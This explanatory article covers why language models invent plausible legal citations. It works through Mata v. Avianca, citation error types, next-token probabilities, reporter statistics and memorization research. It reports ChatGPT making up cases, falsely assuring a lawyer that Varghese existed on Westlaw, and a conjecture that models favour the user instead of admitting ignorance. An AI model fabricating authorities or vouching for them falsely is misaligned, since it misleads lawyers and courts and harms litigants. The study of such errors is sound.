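# Why language models generate plausible but nonexistent case citations

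## What a fabricated case citation is, and how a language model comes to write one

A fabricated case citation is a reference to a court decision that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write such references when a user asks for legal authority. These references usually look complete, with the names of two parties, a volume and page in a series of law reports, a court, a year and often a quotation. Lawyers and people representing themselves have copied many of them into court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a paper from Princeton University (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), identified over 1,000 filings that contained fabricated citations, with the number growing each year.

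The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, which sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses ("tolls") that limit, and he asked ChatGPT for them. The brief that he wrote led off with this one:

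*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

A lawyer would take this line to mean that someone named Varghese sued China Southern Airlines. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals; 925 is the volume, and 1339 is the page on which the decision starts. The brackets give the year and the court, here the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The volume, reporter and first page make up the reporter citation, which should be enough on its own to find the decision. A second page number, the pincite, may follow to mark the passage that the lawyer relies on. Gordon (2025), in *Gardner v. Combs*, found a nonexistent case cited with a pincite, 1014, in another lawyer's brief: "United States v. Masha, 990 F.3d 1005, 1014 (7th Cir. 2021)".

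Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that the reporter citation given for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court, the D.C. Circuit, about unaccompanied immigrant children in federal custody. That decision starts at page 1291, so page 1339 falls 48 pages into it. The volume number does fit the year, since volume 925 prints decisions from 2019. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told Castel that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. In an earlier order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) had already noted that neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the two large commercial legal databases, had the case.

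When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, Schwartz compiled a purported text of *Varghese*, which ChatGPT had also written, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed it. This text cited other decisions, which Castel also looked up. His findings show how a citation can be partly right. "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984)" does not exist, but a real 1984 Eleventh Circuit decision, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, starts on that page. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT placed it at 516 F.3d 1237. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is also real, at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT placed it at 330 B.R. 466, in the reporter for bankruptcy courts. In both Zicherman and BDC, the volume number is correct but the reporter and page are wrong. Two examples prove little, but these look like parts of real citations combined incorrectly.

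### Five kinds of citation error

Some of the citations inside *Varghese* had nothing wrong with their names or numbers. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is where ChatGPT placed it, at 525 U.S. 155, but the words that ChatGPT quoted from it are not there. *In re Rimstat* is also where it should be; it deals with sanctions for attorney misconduct, and ChatGPT cited it in a discussion of bankruptcy. "Fabricated" is the wrong word for these, and a finer vocabulary helps. Liu and colleagues drew up five categories from errors that courts had discussed:

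| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | It corresponds to no real case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Case-name mismatch | The name belongs to one real case, the reporter citation to another | "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", where the case at that page is *Cinel v. Connick* |
| Wrong page reference | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the quotation or point | "830 F.3d at 511" for a passage on page 514 |
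| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the decision | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" |
| Misrepresented holding | The case is real but does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on proving defamatory words that it does not contain |

The first and last examples come from real court papers. The researchers made the other three by altering genuine briefs to build a test for citation-checking software. A single citation can also contain several errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose a nonexistent citation or a mismatched name, but someone must read the opinion itself to find the other errors.

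*Varghese* could belong in either of the top two rows, depending on the definition of "mismatch". *Who Checks the Citations?* reserves the term for a name and a reporter citation that belong to two different real cases, so *Varghese* counts as nonexistent. The researchers' shorter account requires only that the reporter citation lead to a real case other than the named one, which would make *Varghese* a mismatch. The stricter definition is more useful for explaining what a model has done. Correcting the numbers could repair *Zicherman* but not *Varghese*, because the decision it names does not exist.

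Courts have drawn the boundary differently. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein, of the same Manhattan court, ruled in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* on two briefs by the lawyer Tricia Lindsay, whom he ordered to pay $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reprints his reasoning in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*. Gorenstein declined to call a citation fabricated if the case exists and supports the point but is not at the volume or page given. He also excluded citations that were correct except for the case name, and cases on the right topic for which the brief stated the opposite of the holding, though he called these last "grossly misleading". He counted as fabricated only cases that nobody could find by name, and cases that were not at the cited location and had nothing to do with Lindsay's point.

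Suppose a brief cites "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" for a point that *Cinel v. Connick* actually decides. Liu and colleagues would count this as a case-name mismatch. Gorenstein would treat it as a good citation with the wrong name and leave it out. He had reason to be careful because he was deciding whether to punish someone, and people make such mistakes without using software. Liu and colleagues found a federal brief from before the era of language models that cited "216 F.3d 659" when the correct volume was 276.

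His distinction is less helpful for studying models. A lawyer who types 216 for 276 has miscopied a number in front of her, but a model that answers without documents has nothing to copy from, and it produces one wrong digit by the same process that produces a wholly invented case. *Varghese*, at least, is fabricated by either standard.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. Several widely used models cut numbers into chunks of at most three digits, so that 1339 becomes 133 followed by 9. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training a model to do this well is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text is the product of the separate steps:

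P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token and the upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average of −log P for the token that came next in the training text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. The penalty doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, and a correct citation gets a low penalty only to the extent that the training text made it predictable.

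Developers first run this procedure over an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and court decisions. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Given half a legal brief, for example, it writes more of the brief. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, using example conversations, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, or automatic rewards. Post-training changes the probabilities, sometimes a great deal, but the assistant still writes one token at a time.

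Software produces text by sampling, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This makes the answers more repeatable but does not eliminate fabrication, because the most probable next token can still be part of a case that does not exist.

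A closed-book answer draws only on the model's weights and the conversation. The model cannot consult its training documents when it writes one. Its weights preserve some passages well enough for it to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization, but they preserve only general patterns from a great many others.

With retrieval, software first queries a search engine or a database and places the documents it finds in the model's input. The model still predicts tokens, but it can now copy the correct citation from those documents. This can still go wrong, for instance when the search returns the wrong decision or the model misdescribes the right one. Many assistants search only for some questions, so a user may not know whether the assistant searched before giving a particular answer.

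### From a request to a citation

The ChatGPT that Schwartz used in early 2023 answered without looking anything up. He testified that he thought it was "a super search engine", and he wrote in a declaration, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that he had searched it as he would any legal research database. The court record shows that he first asked for an argument that bankruptcy tolls the time limit, and ChatGPT replied with general statements of law and no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that ChatGPT responded by making cases up.

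The record does not include the probabilities behind the replies, so we can only reconstruct how the model arrived at *Varghese* from how such models work. The software converts the request and the earlier conversation into tokens, and the model assigns probabilities to the first token of a reply, then to the next. Schwartz had asked for federal cases about a bankrupt airline, so an airline's name is a likely continuation after a surname and "v." Once "China Southern Airlines" is in the text, the model conditions on it in every later step, just as it does on the words Schwartz typed.

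The model next generated a volume number, then "F.3d", which suits a federal appeal, and then a page number. If the model had memorized a decision between these parties, nearly all the probability for the page number would have fallen on that decision's first page. No such decision existed, so the probability presumably spread over many plausible numbers, and the software drew one of them. The model then added a circuit and a year to complete the citation.

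No program opens the Federal Reporter, queries Westlaw or compares the finished citation with a list of decisions at any stage. Correct citations are produced the same way. If ChatGPT had written the correct "516 U.S. 217" after *Zicherman*, it would have followed the same steps, and none of them would have confirmed the result.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT generated this reply as it had the rest of the conversation, without querying either database. Newer models often generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and may drop a doubtful citation in the process. But without retrieval, a model generates this reasoning from the same weights, so it cannot add a fact that is missing from both the weights and the conversation.

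### Three questions about the output

*Varghese* raises at least three questions, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The *Varghese* citation is believable because it has a real reporter, a real court and a volume that matches its year. Other false citations can be less convincing. For their test data, Liu and colleagues made nonexistent citations by choosing implausible values, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which an experienced California lawyer might well question.

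A language model can reproduce the form of a case citation exactly, but whether it can fill that form with a real case depends on what it learned about individual decisions during pretraining.

A language model can produce "I know of no such case" as readily as any other sequence of tokens. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that invented authorities often favour the user who asked for them, and suggests that this may be because models are more likely to answer wrongly than to admit ignorance. This is a lawyers' conjecture without technical evidence, but better memory alone would not fix such a tendency. Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata had cited no existing authority for his theory of tolling. If no court had ever accepted that theory, even a model with a perfect memory of every published decision could have answered Schwartz's request correctly only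 by saying that it could find nothing.

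## How the regular form of citations makes invented ones believable

American lawyers cite cases in much the same format whatever the case is about. They generally cite the published reporter, and courts refer to earlier opinions by volume and page, according to Free Law Project's *Scanning America's Case Law* (2026). Harvard Law School Library's *Caselaw Access Project* reports that Harvard alone has scanned more than 6.7 million decisions. Most opinions cite several others, so even part of that collection would give a model millions of examples of the format. A particular citation appears far less often. For example, "924 F.3d 831" appears only where somebody cites *Mager v. Wisconsin Central Ltd.*, the one decision it locates.

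### What a model learns first

Training on such text should teach the pattern long before the individual cases, and a controlled experiment shows this order. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on invented biographies. Software wrote these by filling sentence templates with each fictional person's unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted the attributes in new sentences about the same people.

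At first the model learned only which values were common overall. It could predict that a city follows "is a native of", and roughly how often each city occurs, but it did no better than a guesser who had never heard of the person. The researchers calculated such a guesser's average penalty and called it the no-knowledge baseline. The model reached that baseline quickly, then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect names with values only after that period.

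Part of the reason is which earlier words influence each prediction. Early in training, the words that indicate the kind of detail ("is a native of") had more influence than the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the name had its proper influence from the start and the plateau disappeared. Citations have a similar structure. A page number follows "F.3d" whichever case is cited, so a model can learn to write a plausible number while making little use of the case name. The model in this experiment was tiny and the biographies were artificial, but the sequence held when the researchers changed the model's size, the number of people and the training settings.

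Larger models trained on ordinary text learn skills in a comparable order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine openly released models through pretraining and tested them on 91 small tasks. The models learned to copy first, then to do many simple string operations, and later to recall simple world knowledge, such as the capital of a country. None of the tasks involved citations, but continuing a fixed format is surely closer to copying than to recalling a fact.

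A model has to master the form of a citation before its inventions can deceive anyone. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that older models, which predicted each word from the previous two, mostly wrote gibberish, so believable falsehoods were not a major problem.

### One citation, field by field

The probability that a model writes a particular citation is the product of a probability for each field, taken in the order of writing:

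P(citation) = P(name) × P(volume | name) × P(reporter | name, volume) × P(page | name, volume, reporter) × P(court | all earlier fields) × P(year | all earlier fields)

Every factor also depends on the user's request and the rest of the conversation, which limit the likely values of some fields a great deal and of others very little.

The type of case makes part of its name predictable. A passenger injured on an international flight sues an airline, and the United States is a party in a federal prosecution. In the Caselaw Access Project's *888 F.3d*, Harvard's list of the decisions in one volume from 2018, 37 of the 136 names begin with "United States v." The other party's surname is much harder to predict, but almost any surname is believable.

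The kind of court determines the reporter, and the volume and year almost determine each other. All but one of the 136 decisions in volume 888 date from 2018. Volume numbers also rise fairly steadily over time, from 100 in 1996 to 250 in 2001 and 994 in 2021, so a model that had learned a few of these pairs could estimate the rest. The volume often comes before the year in a citation, so the model writes the volume first and then has to produce a year that matches it.

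Context helps least in predicting the page number, but it still narrows the choice somewhat, because the volumes print the courts' decisions in roughly numerical order and then repeat the sequence. The free website OpenJurist lists nine Eleventh Circuit decisions in *924 F.3d*, the volume just before the one that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese*. They all start on pages 1134 to 1180 or 1330 to 1370. Page 1339 would therefore have suited an Eleventh Circuit case in that volume, although in volume 925 it falls inside a D.C. Circuit opinion. A random page would land in one of the Eleventh Circuit's ranges about one time in twelve, so the match may be luck, and one citation can't show whether ChatGPT had learned the order of the courts.

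### How many citations are possible, and how many are real

The Library of Congress catalogues the third series of the Federal Reporter as volumes 1 to 999. The series ran from 1993 to 2021, or about 35 volumes a year. The number of decisions in a volume varies. OpenJurist lists 194 in *100 F.3d*, 159 in *250 F.3d*, 135 in *926 F.3d* and 81 in *994 F.3d*. Volume 924 has about 130, excluding duplicate entries. Together with volume 888, these volumes average roughly 140 decisions. The last decision starts near page 1370 in volumes 888, 924 and 994, and on page 1576 in volume 100.

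The series has about 1,400 pages and 140 decisions per volume, so about 140,000 of its roughly 1.4 million pairs of volume and page, or one in ten, mark the start of a decision. Volume 888 is close to this ratio, with 133 different starting pages out of 1,374 (three pairs of decisions share a starting page).

This estimate comes from six volumes and leaves out the brief unpublished rulings that some volumes list in tables. Justia's list for *25 F.3d* includes them and has 870 entries, but many of them share a page, so they add few starting pages. Harvard's collection has 6.7 million cases on about 40 million pages, or about one case every six pages, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimate.

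An invented page number has about a one-in-ten chance of being the first page of some decision. Otherwise it usually falls in the middle of one, as page 1339 did for *Varghese*. Either way, a reader who opens the volume to that page finds a real opinion. The chance that a random volume and page number belong to a particular case is about one in 1.4 million, or one in 1,400 if the volume is already right. The odds are slightly better for common names, since volume 100 alone prints two decisions called *United States v. Lopez*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts its formal argument by dividing plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and for case citations the errors far outnumber the valid ones.

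Suppose, then, that a user asks for a federal appeals decision from 2019 and the model has written "Mager v. Wisconsin Central Ltd." It has learned how citations look but remembers nothing about this case. If it treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely, the correct citation gets these probabilities:

| Field | Correct value | Probability | Penalty (−log P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 924 | 1 in 35 | 3.6 |
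| Reporter | F.3d | nearly 1 | about 0 |
| Page | 831 | 1 in 1,400 | 7.2 |
| Court | 6th Cir. | 1 in 13 | 2.6 |
| Year | 2019 | nearly 1 | about 0 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct citation a chance of about 1 in 640,000. The penalty of 7.2 for the page corresponds to the no-knowledge baseline in the biography experiment, which is the best average score for a model that knows which page numbers occur but nothing about the case. A model that had memorized *Mager* would bring every penalty in the column close to zero. Without that memory, a model will almost certainly print one of the other 640,000 or so combinations, all of which are just as well formed. Learning where each court's decisions appear would improve the odds for the page to perhaps 1 in 200, since Sixth Circuit decisions take up about 200 pages of volume 924.

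The parts of an invented citation can fit together well. Liu and colleagues at Princeton give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", which a ChatGPT model produced in their experiments. The second series of the Federal Reporter ended with volume 999 in 1993, so volume 995 fits the year. The pincite comes four pages after the supposed first page, which is reasonable when decisions average about ten pages. Someone who knew the reporters well could examine every number without finding a reason for suspicion. The location is real, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

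### No field for doubt

A lawyer who half-remembers a decision can tell a colleague that it came from the Eleventh Circuit, probably in 2019, but a citation has no place to mark a detail as uncertain. Once a model has written "Varghese v.", the likely continuations all name a second party and then complete the rest of the citation.

Lawyers normally write a citation with the decision in front of them, so legal text contains few citations abandoned midway because the writer was unsure. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the general point with the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. They note that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training data do not contain such retractions. The invented case name "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" also has no true completion, but the model generated that name itself.

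Sampling also hides whatever uncertainty the model had, because "1339" looks the same to the reader whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.001.

Some researchers have blamed this kind of error on writing one token at a time, because a model can begin a plausible sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that this can't be the statistical reason. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a model that gave no probability to complete false citations would also give none to an opening that only a false citation can complete. They concede that limited computation may keep real models from achieving this. If they are right, the error in *Varghese* occurred when ChatGPT generated the name, and it then completed the false citation in the usual format. An assistant can still express doubt outside the citation, by stopping before it begins one or by adding a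 warning afterwards.

### Whether the format causes fabrication

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who has collected 1,600 examples of court documents containing AI errors, told the news agency AFP that legal citations always look alike, so "it's easy for an AI to follow a template and generate fake ones". He added that no lawyer knows all past cases, and that the only way to know whether one exists is to check (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

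The regular form of citations explains why a fake is easy to write and hard to spot. It doesn't explain why a model writes a fake instead of a real citation, since a model that had stored every decision would use the same template and fill it in correctly. The text that ChatGPT wrote for *Varghese* cites *Tseng* correctly and *Zicherman* to the wrong reporter, both in the same format.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton ran a larger comparison, giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reporter citation. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.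 The format of American citations stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the twentyfold fall or the later rise.

GPT-4o did not improve by keeping to famous cases, either. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The models differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference reduced the errors.

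The format does contribute to error in one respect, because a citation needs exact numbers and the model may have retained only rough details of the case. Suppose a model has learned that the Sixth Circuit decided *Mager* in 2019. It could state that correctly in an ordinary sentence, but if the user asks for a citation, it must also supply the volume and page. If it has to guess them, its chance of being right is about 1 in 49,000, or 1 in 7,000 if it has also learned the order of the courts.

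### Articles, DOIs and web addresses

References to scholarly articles have much the same structure. The subject suggests a journal and the year narrows the volume, but the page depends on the particular article. Kalai and Vempala class such references as arbitrary facts, meaning no rule determines which of the plausible ones are true, and they expect vastly more of them to be false than true.

A DOI, the permanent identifier a publisher assigns to an article, begins with a prefix shared by many of the publisher's articles and ends with a suffix unique to one. A model can learn the prefix from thousands of examples but must usually memorize the suffix. Web addresses similarly combine a familiar domain name with a path to one page.

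A made-up DOI or web address usually leads nowhere, as anyone can discover by clicking it. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, so most made-up ISBNs fail a simple sum. Reporter citations have no check digit. A reader can check whether the volume matches the year and, more loosely, whether the page fits the court, but can test little else without looking up the case.

Kalai and Vempala do not think that models are bound to invent article references. Authors list their papers on CVs and web pages, and several indexes repeat the details, so most references should appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause, because the weights must store a great deal besides article titles. For court decisions, too, the risk of invention depends largely on how many other texts repeat the name and the numbers together.

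## Why most individual cases are poorly remembered

Memorization is a matter of degree. For *Mager v. Wisconsin Central Ltd.*, the Sixth Circuit decision at 924 F.3d 831, a model that has learned how the reporters work but nothing about the case gives page 831 a probability of about 1 in 1,400. A model with a faint memory of the case might give that page 1 in 5, and one with a strong memory 99 in 100. At 1 in 5, sampling will produce a wrong page four times out of five. At temperature zero, the same model would print the right page every time, provided that no other number had a higher probability.

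A model can also retain some fields of a citation and lose others, such as the court but not the page.

### What repetition does

Each time the *Mager* citation appears in the training text, training adjusts the model's weights a little to make the citation's tokens more probable. The model uses the same weights to predict the rest of the text, so adjustments for other passages can weaken this effect. Training repeatedly reinforces a citation that appears thousands of times, but not one that appears only once.

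As a rough estimate, a model with no memory of *Mager* receives a total next-token prediction penalty of about 13.4 for the volume, page and court (3.6 + 7.2 + 2.6). Storing the citation would lower the total penalty over the training text by up to 13.4 for each time it appears, which is 67 for 5 appearances and 67,000 for 5,000. Learning that volume 924 dates from 2019 helps with every citation to any of the 130 or so decisions in the volume. Since a model has a limited number of weights, training should favour general patterns and often-repeated items over single page numbers.

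This is only a way of keeping track, since the procedure doesn't compare items and choose between them, but it is consistent with experiments. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) describes earlier research in which models were more likely to reproduce text that was repeated in their training data. The probability rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 100 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Other researchers found that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of the training documents cover the subject.

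### How often a case citation appears

According to *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), developers have trained language models on American court opinions, which are in the public domain. A model may therefore have processed the whole *Mager* opinion, which could teach it the names, the facts and the ruling, but not necessarily the citation. A court issues an opinion under a docket number, and the publisher assigns the volume and page later. Some websites print the citation above the opinion, but otherwise it appears mainly where somebody cites the case.

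Few cases can receive many citations. In a complete collection, each citation made by one decision is received by another, so decisions receive as many citations on average as they make. If the average opinion cited ten others, the 6.7 million decisions in Harvard's collection would receive an average of ten citations each, but famous cases receive far more. If one decision in a thousand received 5,000 citations, those decisions would account for half the total, leaving an average of about five for each of the rest. Briefs, articles and websites also mention cases, though they probably favour well-known ones too.

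These figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that the cases cited in the Princeton experiment were far from typical, since even GPT-4o's lowest median was over 100 citations. Many decisions may have their citation in the training text only once, or not at all. (Facts that appear exactly once, counted against the number of training examples, give the singleton rate.)

Some parts of a case citation appear more often than others. After the first full citation, a lawyer usually shortens it to something like "*Mager*, 924 F.3d at 836" or just "*Mager*", so the name appears most often. The longer of these forms repeats the volume and reporter but replaces the case's first page, 831, with the page the lawyer is discussing. A model therefore sees the name with many different page numbers, and the first page may be only one of them.

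### Random federal cases

Dahl and colleagues tested what models had retained about American cases. They drew 5,000 decisions at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where trials take place. They balanced the samples by year and, for the lower courts, by circuit or state, so an obscure ruling was as likely to be chosen as a famous one from the same year and place.

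The researchers tested four models available in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They sent more than 800,000 queries covering 14 kinds of question, from whether a case existed and who wrote the opinion to what the court had held. On questions that the researchers could check against records, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, and the Princeton comparison found far fewer false citations in later ones, so the pattern of errors is more useful today than the rates.

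Across all the checkable questions, the models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Repetition seems to explain part of this, since lower courts everywhere cite the Supreme Court, but part of it comes from the format of citations. One question required the models to name the court that decided a case from its citation. "U.S." in a citation always means the Supreme Court, so three of the models made no errors there and Llama 2 made almost none. A case in the Federal Reporter could come from any of 13 courts, and one in the Federal Supplement, which prints district court decisions, from any of 94. GPT-4's error rates on this question were 49% for the courts of appeals and 83% for the district courts. Random guessing would give about 92% and 99%, so GPT-4 had retained something about both, but the question was much harder for lower court cases because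 there were more possible answers.

Asking for the citation itself is a better test. The researchers gave each model the name of a case, after three worked examples, and got these rates of wrong answers:

| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |

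Three models follow the expected order, and GPT-4 reverses it. GPT-4 may have declined to answer more often for obscure cases, and the researchers did not count "I don't know" as an error. That seems more likely than GPT-4 having learned district court citations better than Supreme Court ones. The researchers say that such answers were generally rare, but the rate must have been high for some questions. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals decision, its error rate was 0% without worked examples and 100% with them, which makes sense only if it had declined in the first setting. The Supreme Court sample also goes back to 1794 and weights every year equally, so it contains many old cases that few people cite now.

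Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids most of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, a score that counts citations to a case, giving more weight to citations from heavily cited cases. The models made errors less often on cases with higher scores. For every model except Llama 2, the error rate fell most steeply above the 90th percentile, so even within the country's most cited court, these models did markedly better only on about the top tenth of cases.

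The age of a case mattered too. The models made the fewest errors about decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and the most about the oldest and newest ones. The newest cases in the sample date from 2015, well before these models were released, so the training text could have included them. The models probably made more errors about these cases because other writers had had less time to cite them.

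The results for the courts of appeals don't fit as easily. The models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Lawyers' opinion of a court evidently doesn't predict how much a model retains about its cases. A more direct test would count how often each case appears in the training text, but this study used only substitutes for that count.

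A model that doesn't know who wrote a Supreme Court opinion still assigns a probability to each possible name, and it gives some justices too high a probability. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 favoured Justice John McLean, both of whom sat in the nineteenth century.

### One hundred academic references

Niimi looked more closely at which parts of a reference a model recalls correctly. The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without access to search, on academic papers instead of cases. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. It could leave a field empty if unsure, but could not add any explanation. Niimi then looked up all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar.

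Only 15 of the 100 references were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Classifying references only as real or fake would have missed the most common result, a real paper with false details.

Niimi also measured how closely each generated reference resembled the real one, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical. This similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Niimi reports this correlation for 81 references, although 83 matched real papers. On the fitted line, a paper with ten times as many citations has a similarity about 0.2 higher. Citation count accounts for 56% of the variation.

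Niimi derives two thresholds from these data. A curve fitted to the similarity scores reaches its midpoint at about 90 citations, and Niimi interprets this as the point where the model starts to recall references instead of composing them. Niimi concludes that the model reproduces references almost word for word above about 1,200 citations. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), rounded the two figures to 100 and 1,000.

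More citations clearly helped GPT-4.1 produce a correct reference, but did not guarantee one. The upper threshold is only the citation count of the least-cited paper among those that the model reproduced almost perfectly. Niimi's examples of errors include papers above it, with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The 17 invented papers have no citations, so they presumably all belong in the less-cited half of the sample. If so, the average scores that Niimi gives for the two halves imply that the model got about 12 of the 49 most-cited papers completely right, against 3 of the other 51.

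For the 68 partly correct references, Niimi checked seven fields separately. The accuracy of titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count. Co-author and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi notes that people mention a paper's title and first author in all sorts of text but seldom give its volume and pages outside a reference list.

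The year had no relationship with citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 chose a year when the paper's field was active rather than recalling the year of the particular paper. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as the sample year in the template. All four of Niimi's detailed examples of errors have the year 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The template also placed the year before the title, so the model probably had to write a year before naming the paper.

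Later fields in the citation then matched the wrong year. GPT-4.1 placed a 2022 paper on "Switch Transformers" in volume 36 of a conference series. That series had reached volume 33 in 2020, so volume 36 would correspond to 2023. In the same way, a false case citation can have a volume and year that match each other and still be wrong.

Sometimes a model may remember only part of a number. A well-known 2020 paper on retrieval occupies pages 9459 to 9474, but GPT-4.1 listed its pages as 945 to 963. If GPT-4.1 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, as several other models do, it wrote the first chunk of 9459 correctly, 945, and left out the final 9. The match could also be a coincidence.

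The paper with 19,612 citations shows a different kind of error. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and others have written surveys on the subject. GPT-4.1 combined details from these well-known sources into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist, with the 2014 title, the journal of the 2020 article, and a subtitle suited to a survey, "A Review and New Perspectives".

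Niimi compares this blending to a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory. Stored patterns in the network are like valleys in a landscape, and recall is like a ball rolling into the nearest one. If two valleys are close together, they can merge, and the ball then settles at a point that matches neither pattern. Niimi does not claim to have found such a process inside GPT-4.1.

Legal case names are often similar enough that a model can blend them. Many grand jury cases, for example, have almost the same name. In the Princeton experiment, a ChatGPT model invented "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", which may combine several of them.

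Niimi expects court decisions to follow the same pattern as academic papers, but did not test any. The study covers 100 English-language references in one field, all from one model. GPT-4.1 chose the papers, so it presumably named ones it had some memory of, whereas Dahl and colleagues chose their cases at random. A lawyer's request falls between the two, because the lawyer sets the topic and the model picks the case. The figures of 90 and 1,200 citations shouldn't be applied to case law, because people cite cases differently and the training text may repeat each citation more or less often.

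### Real names with wrong numbers

The invented *Varghese* opinion appears to show partial recall of a case. ChatGPT kept the volume number of *Zicherman* but changed the rest of the citation, from 516 U.S. 217 to 516 F.3d 1237. The third series of the Federal Reporter had passed volume 900 by 2019, so a volume chosen at random would have been 516 less than once in 900 tries. ChatGPT also kept the volume number of *In re BDC 56 LLC*. Two such matches in one short text are hard to explain by chance, although comparing enough numbers will always produce some matches.

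ChatGPT may have kept the volume number 516 but lost the page number 217 because later opinions repeat "516 U.S. at" with many different page numbers, which would link *Zicherman* more strongly to 516 than to 217. But those opinions repeat "U.S." just as often, and ChatGPT replaced it with "F.3d". The surrounding text may have caused this, since ChatGPT was writing a supposed Eleventh Circuit opinion, where "F.3d" very often follows a volume number. Page 1237 was then a reasonable continuation of "516 F.3d". The resulting citation doesn't fit the real case, which dates from 1996, because volume 516 of F.3d would date from about 2008.

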